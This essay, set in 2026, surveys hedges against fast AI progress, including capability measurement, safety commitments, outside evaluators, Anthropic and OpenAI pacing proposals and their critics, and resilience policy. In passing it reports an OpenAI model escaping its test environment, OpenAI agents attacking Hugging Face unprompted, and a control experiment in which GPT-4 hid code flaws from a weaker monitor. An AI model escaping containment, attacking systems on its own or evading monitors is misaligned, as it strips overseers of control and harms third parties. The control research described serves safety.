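| Hedge | Cost | How easy to undo | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the pace of progress | Low | Easy | Change of rate |
| Commitments triggered by tests | Low until a test triggers them | Easy, perhaps too easy | Change of rate |
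| Outside evaluators | Low, with some risk to trade secrets | Easy | Fast progress hidden inside companies |
| Waiting periods and limits on capability | High | Rules can end, but lost time can't be recovered | AI that speeds up its own development |
| Safety methods that don't need small steps | Moderate | Easy to stop, and the knowledge remains | Jump |
| General resilience | Moderate to high | Mostly easy | Any speed |
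| Financial hedges | A small expected loss | Easy | Fast growth with working markets |

### Measuring the pace

Measurements can detect a change in the rate of progress, but only after a delay. After a speed-up like Anthropic's, the new trend takes about four months to rise five points above the old one on the capabilities index, which is roughly the gap needed to distinguish a speed-up from errors in the scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's speed-up began in October 2025, and published this independent estimate in November 2026.

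Good measurements also help people avoid acting too early. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of mathematically proving that all the software in power grids and other vital systems is secure. This would be extremely expensive now, but AI may suddenly make it cheap. It recommends measuring AI's progress at such tasks and fixing slow government purchasing rules in the meantime, so that agencies can move quickly when the price falls.

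It calls the time between the first sign of a new ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If tests showed that an early model could help someone make a biological weapon, governments could use that time to stockpile protective equipment and test waste water for new diseases. The buffer exists only if companies test their models before release and share the results. After a large jump, the ability could also far exceed what governments had prepared for.

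### Commitments and outside evaluators

Some companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model passes a certain test. Such a promise is an attractive hedge because companies give up little if progress is slow and no model passes the test. But if progress is fast, they have to give up much more to keep the promise, and they have to do so when competition is fiercest.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration",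 according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised that the company would report on where it stood.

Laws would be harder to withdraw, but someone would first have to define the tests. OpenAI published a framework for American regulation in mid-2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified the limits on state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessment bodies. Most of these thresholds, methods and bodies did not exist yet.

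Outside evaluators can check whether companies keep their promises. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Bank supervisors sometimes work similarly inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and had started by the end of November.

McCandlish describes METR's study of Anthropic as a separate project but a good example of what such access can reveal, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.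 Evaluators of this kind can report a danger but have no power to stop a company.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The most ambitious hedges would slow AI development itself. Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September.

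That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

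On 30 November he then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would cover only the leading companies and require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. A government agency could block a model that was too dangerous. Companies could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. They would also have to delay further training if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

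Anthropic took some steps itself, which Amodei calls experiments. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security, and more than a hundred others were due to follow. But smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

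Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but the comparison isn't exact. A control rod absorbs neutrons, which lowers the multiplication factor *k*, while a waiting period lengthens each generation without changing *k*. The effect of a waiting period depends on how long a generation would otherwise last. The table assumes that no one does useful work on the next model during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller than the table shows.

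| Time between models without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 38% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 71% slower |
| 10 days | 58% slower | 88% slower |

However good AI became at research, a company could produce at most 26 generations a year with the shorter wait and about five with the longer one. The wait would have little effect while progress is fairly slow and the most effect in a runaway acceleration. Developers might get around the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as a new frontier model. Each generation might also bring a larger advance.

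On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limiting how far AI surpasses people and said the limit could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

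OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published his company's in reply on 4 December.

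Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this kind of measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed much of the speed-up of 2024.

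By early December 2026, the legal measures and the common limits were still proposals. The delays inside individual companies were in effect, but each company could end its own delay.

### Objections to pacing

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that these measures are much too weak. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

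At the current pace, he is right that 14 days makes little difference, and the six-week delay doesn't make much more. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, losing six weeks in a year still leaves it improving them about 1.8 times as fast. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and wants a longer one required by law.

Häggström's comparison also depends on the kind of danger. If AI gets more dangerous gradually, slower progress gives people time to notice and react. If the danger is like a cliff that nobody can see, slowing down only delays the fall. Slower progress is therefore a much better hedge against a change of rate than against a jump, unless researchers use the extra time to find out where the cliff is.

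A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian countries might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody can build AI safely.

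Other critics think that slowing down gives rivals an advantage. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Amodei would protect the rest with controls on chip exports. Only common rules would solve the problem among American companies, and some agreements between competitors may need the government's help to be legal.

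Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But he criticizes Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, because it also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that strict rules would help companies that can already afford many lawyers. Limiting the law to the largest developers only partly solves this problem, since a small company would face the same rules once it reached the frontier. Le Pogam also argues that Amodei does not explain who would keep the regulator honest. This concern applies to any regulator, but it is more serious when one agency can block a technology that affects the whole economy.

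The last objection is that people would die because of the delay. The Institute for Progress cites a list of medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that together could save about 3.6 million lives a year. If slowing AI by six weeks also delayed all of them by six weeks, about 400,000 people who might have lived would die. The true number would be far smaller, because vaccines depend mainly on trials and funding. Even with 400,000 deaths, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 20,000. But nobody can measure changes that small, so both sides must rely on judgment.

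### Safety methods that can survive a jump

Plans to have one AI system supervise a slightly more capable one depend on progress coming in small steps. Researchers who want to hedge against a jump can work on supervision methods that allow a larger capability gap between the two systems.

The clearest example is mathematical proof. A simple program can check each step of a proof, even if a much more capable system wrote it. If an AI writes a program and a proof that the program never sends data outside a certain network, people don't need to understand how the AI came up with either. This works only for properties that someone can state exactly, which rules out "does no harm".

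Security also depends less on AI progress being gradual. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. Restricting what a model can reach is useful even if its abilities arrive all at once, though a sufficiently capable model may find a way out, as one of OpenAI's did.

A third approach assumes that the AI is working against its users. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, could stop GPT-4 from hiding flaws in code. GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program looked, and people checked the most suspicious ones. The method caught most of the planted flaws while keeping much of GPT-4's usefulness. But it would presumably fail if the gap between the two models became large enough, so it is only a partial hedge against a jump.

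### Resilience and money

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people who disagree about the speed of progress should favour policies that help in many possible futures. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Examples include systems for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against hacking, most of which would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

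They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a single flaw or break-in could then affect everyone and fewer people would be able to work on defences. Since one hedge conflicts with another here, the Institute for Progress suggests deciding field by field whether to restrict access. In cybersecurity, the same AI that finds a weakness can also help repair it, so wide access may be safe enough. In biology, a new virus could spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines, so some restrictions make sense as well as better defences.

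Fast progress could also leave too little time for resilience to work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the technological and political events of the twentieth century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with people still thinking and sleeping at their usual speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Institutions that need months to respond have to agree in advance on what they will do.

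Governments can also protect people from losing their incomes. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed wage insurance, investment accounts for citizens and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance covers part of the pay workers lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. It costs little if few jobs disappear but becomes very expensive if many disappear at once, and the government would then need a way to tax the new profits.

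Individuals can hedge by owning shares in companies that would gain from fast progress. Suppose a worker invests $10,000 in shares and would gain $40,000 if AI progress is fast and lose $5,000 if it is slow. At a 10% chance of fast progress, the average result is a loss of $500, which is a reasonable price for insurance against losing a career. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so investors can now buy shares in one of the leading developers directly.

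Such shares pay out only if the profits go to shareholders and the owners can still spend them. They would be worthless in the disasters that worry Amodei and Häggström most. They also give their owners a financial reason to oppose any slowdown.
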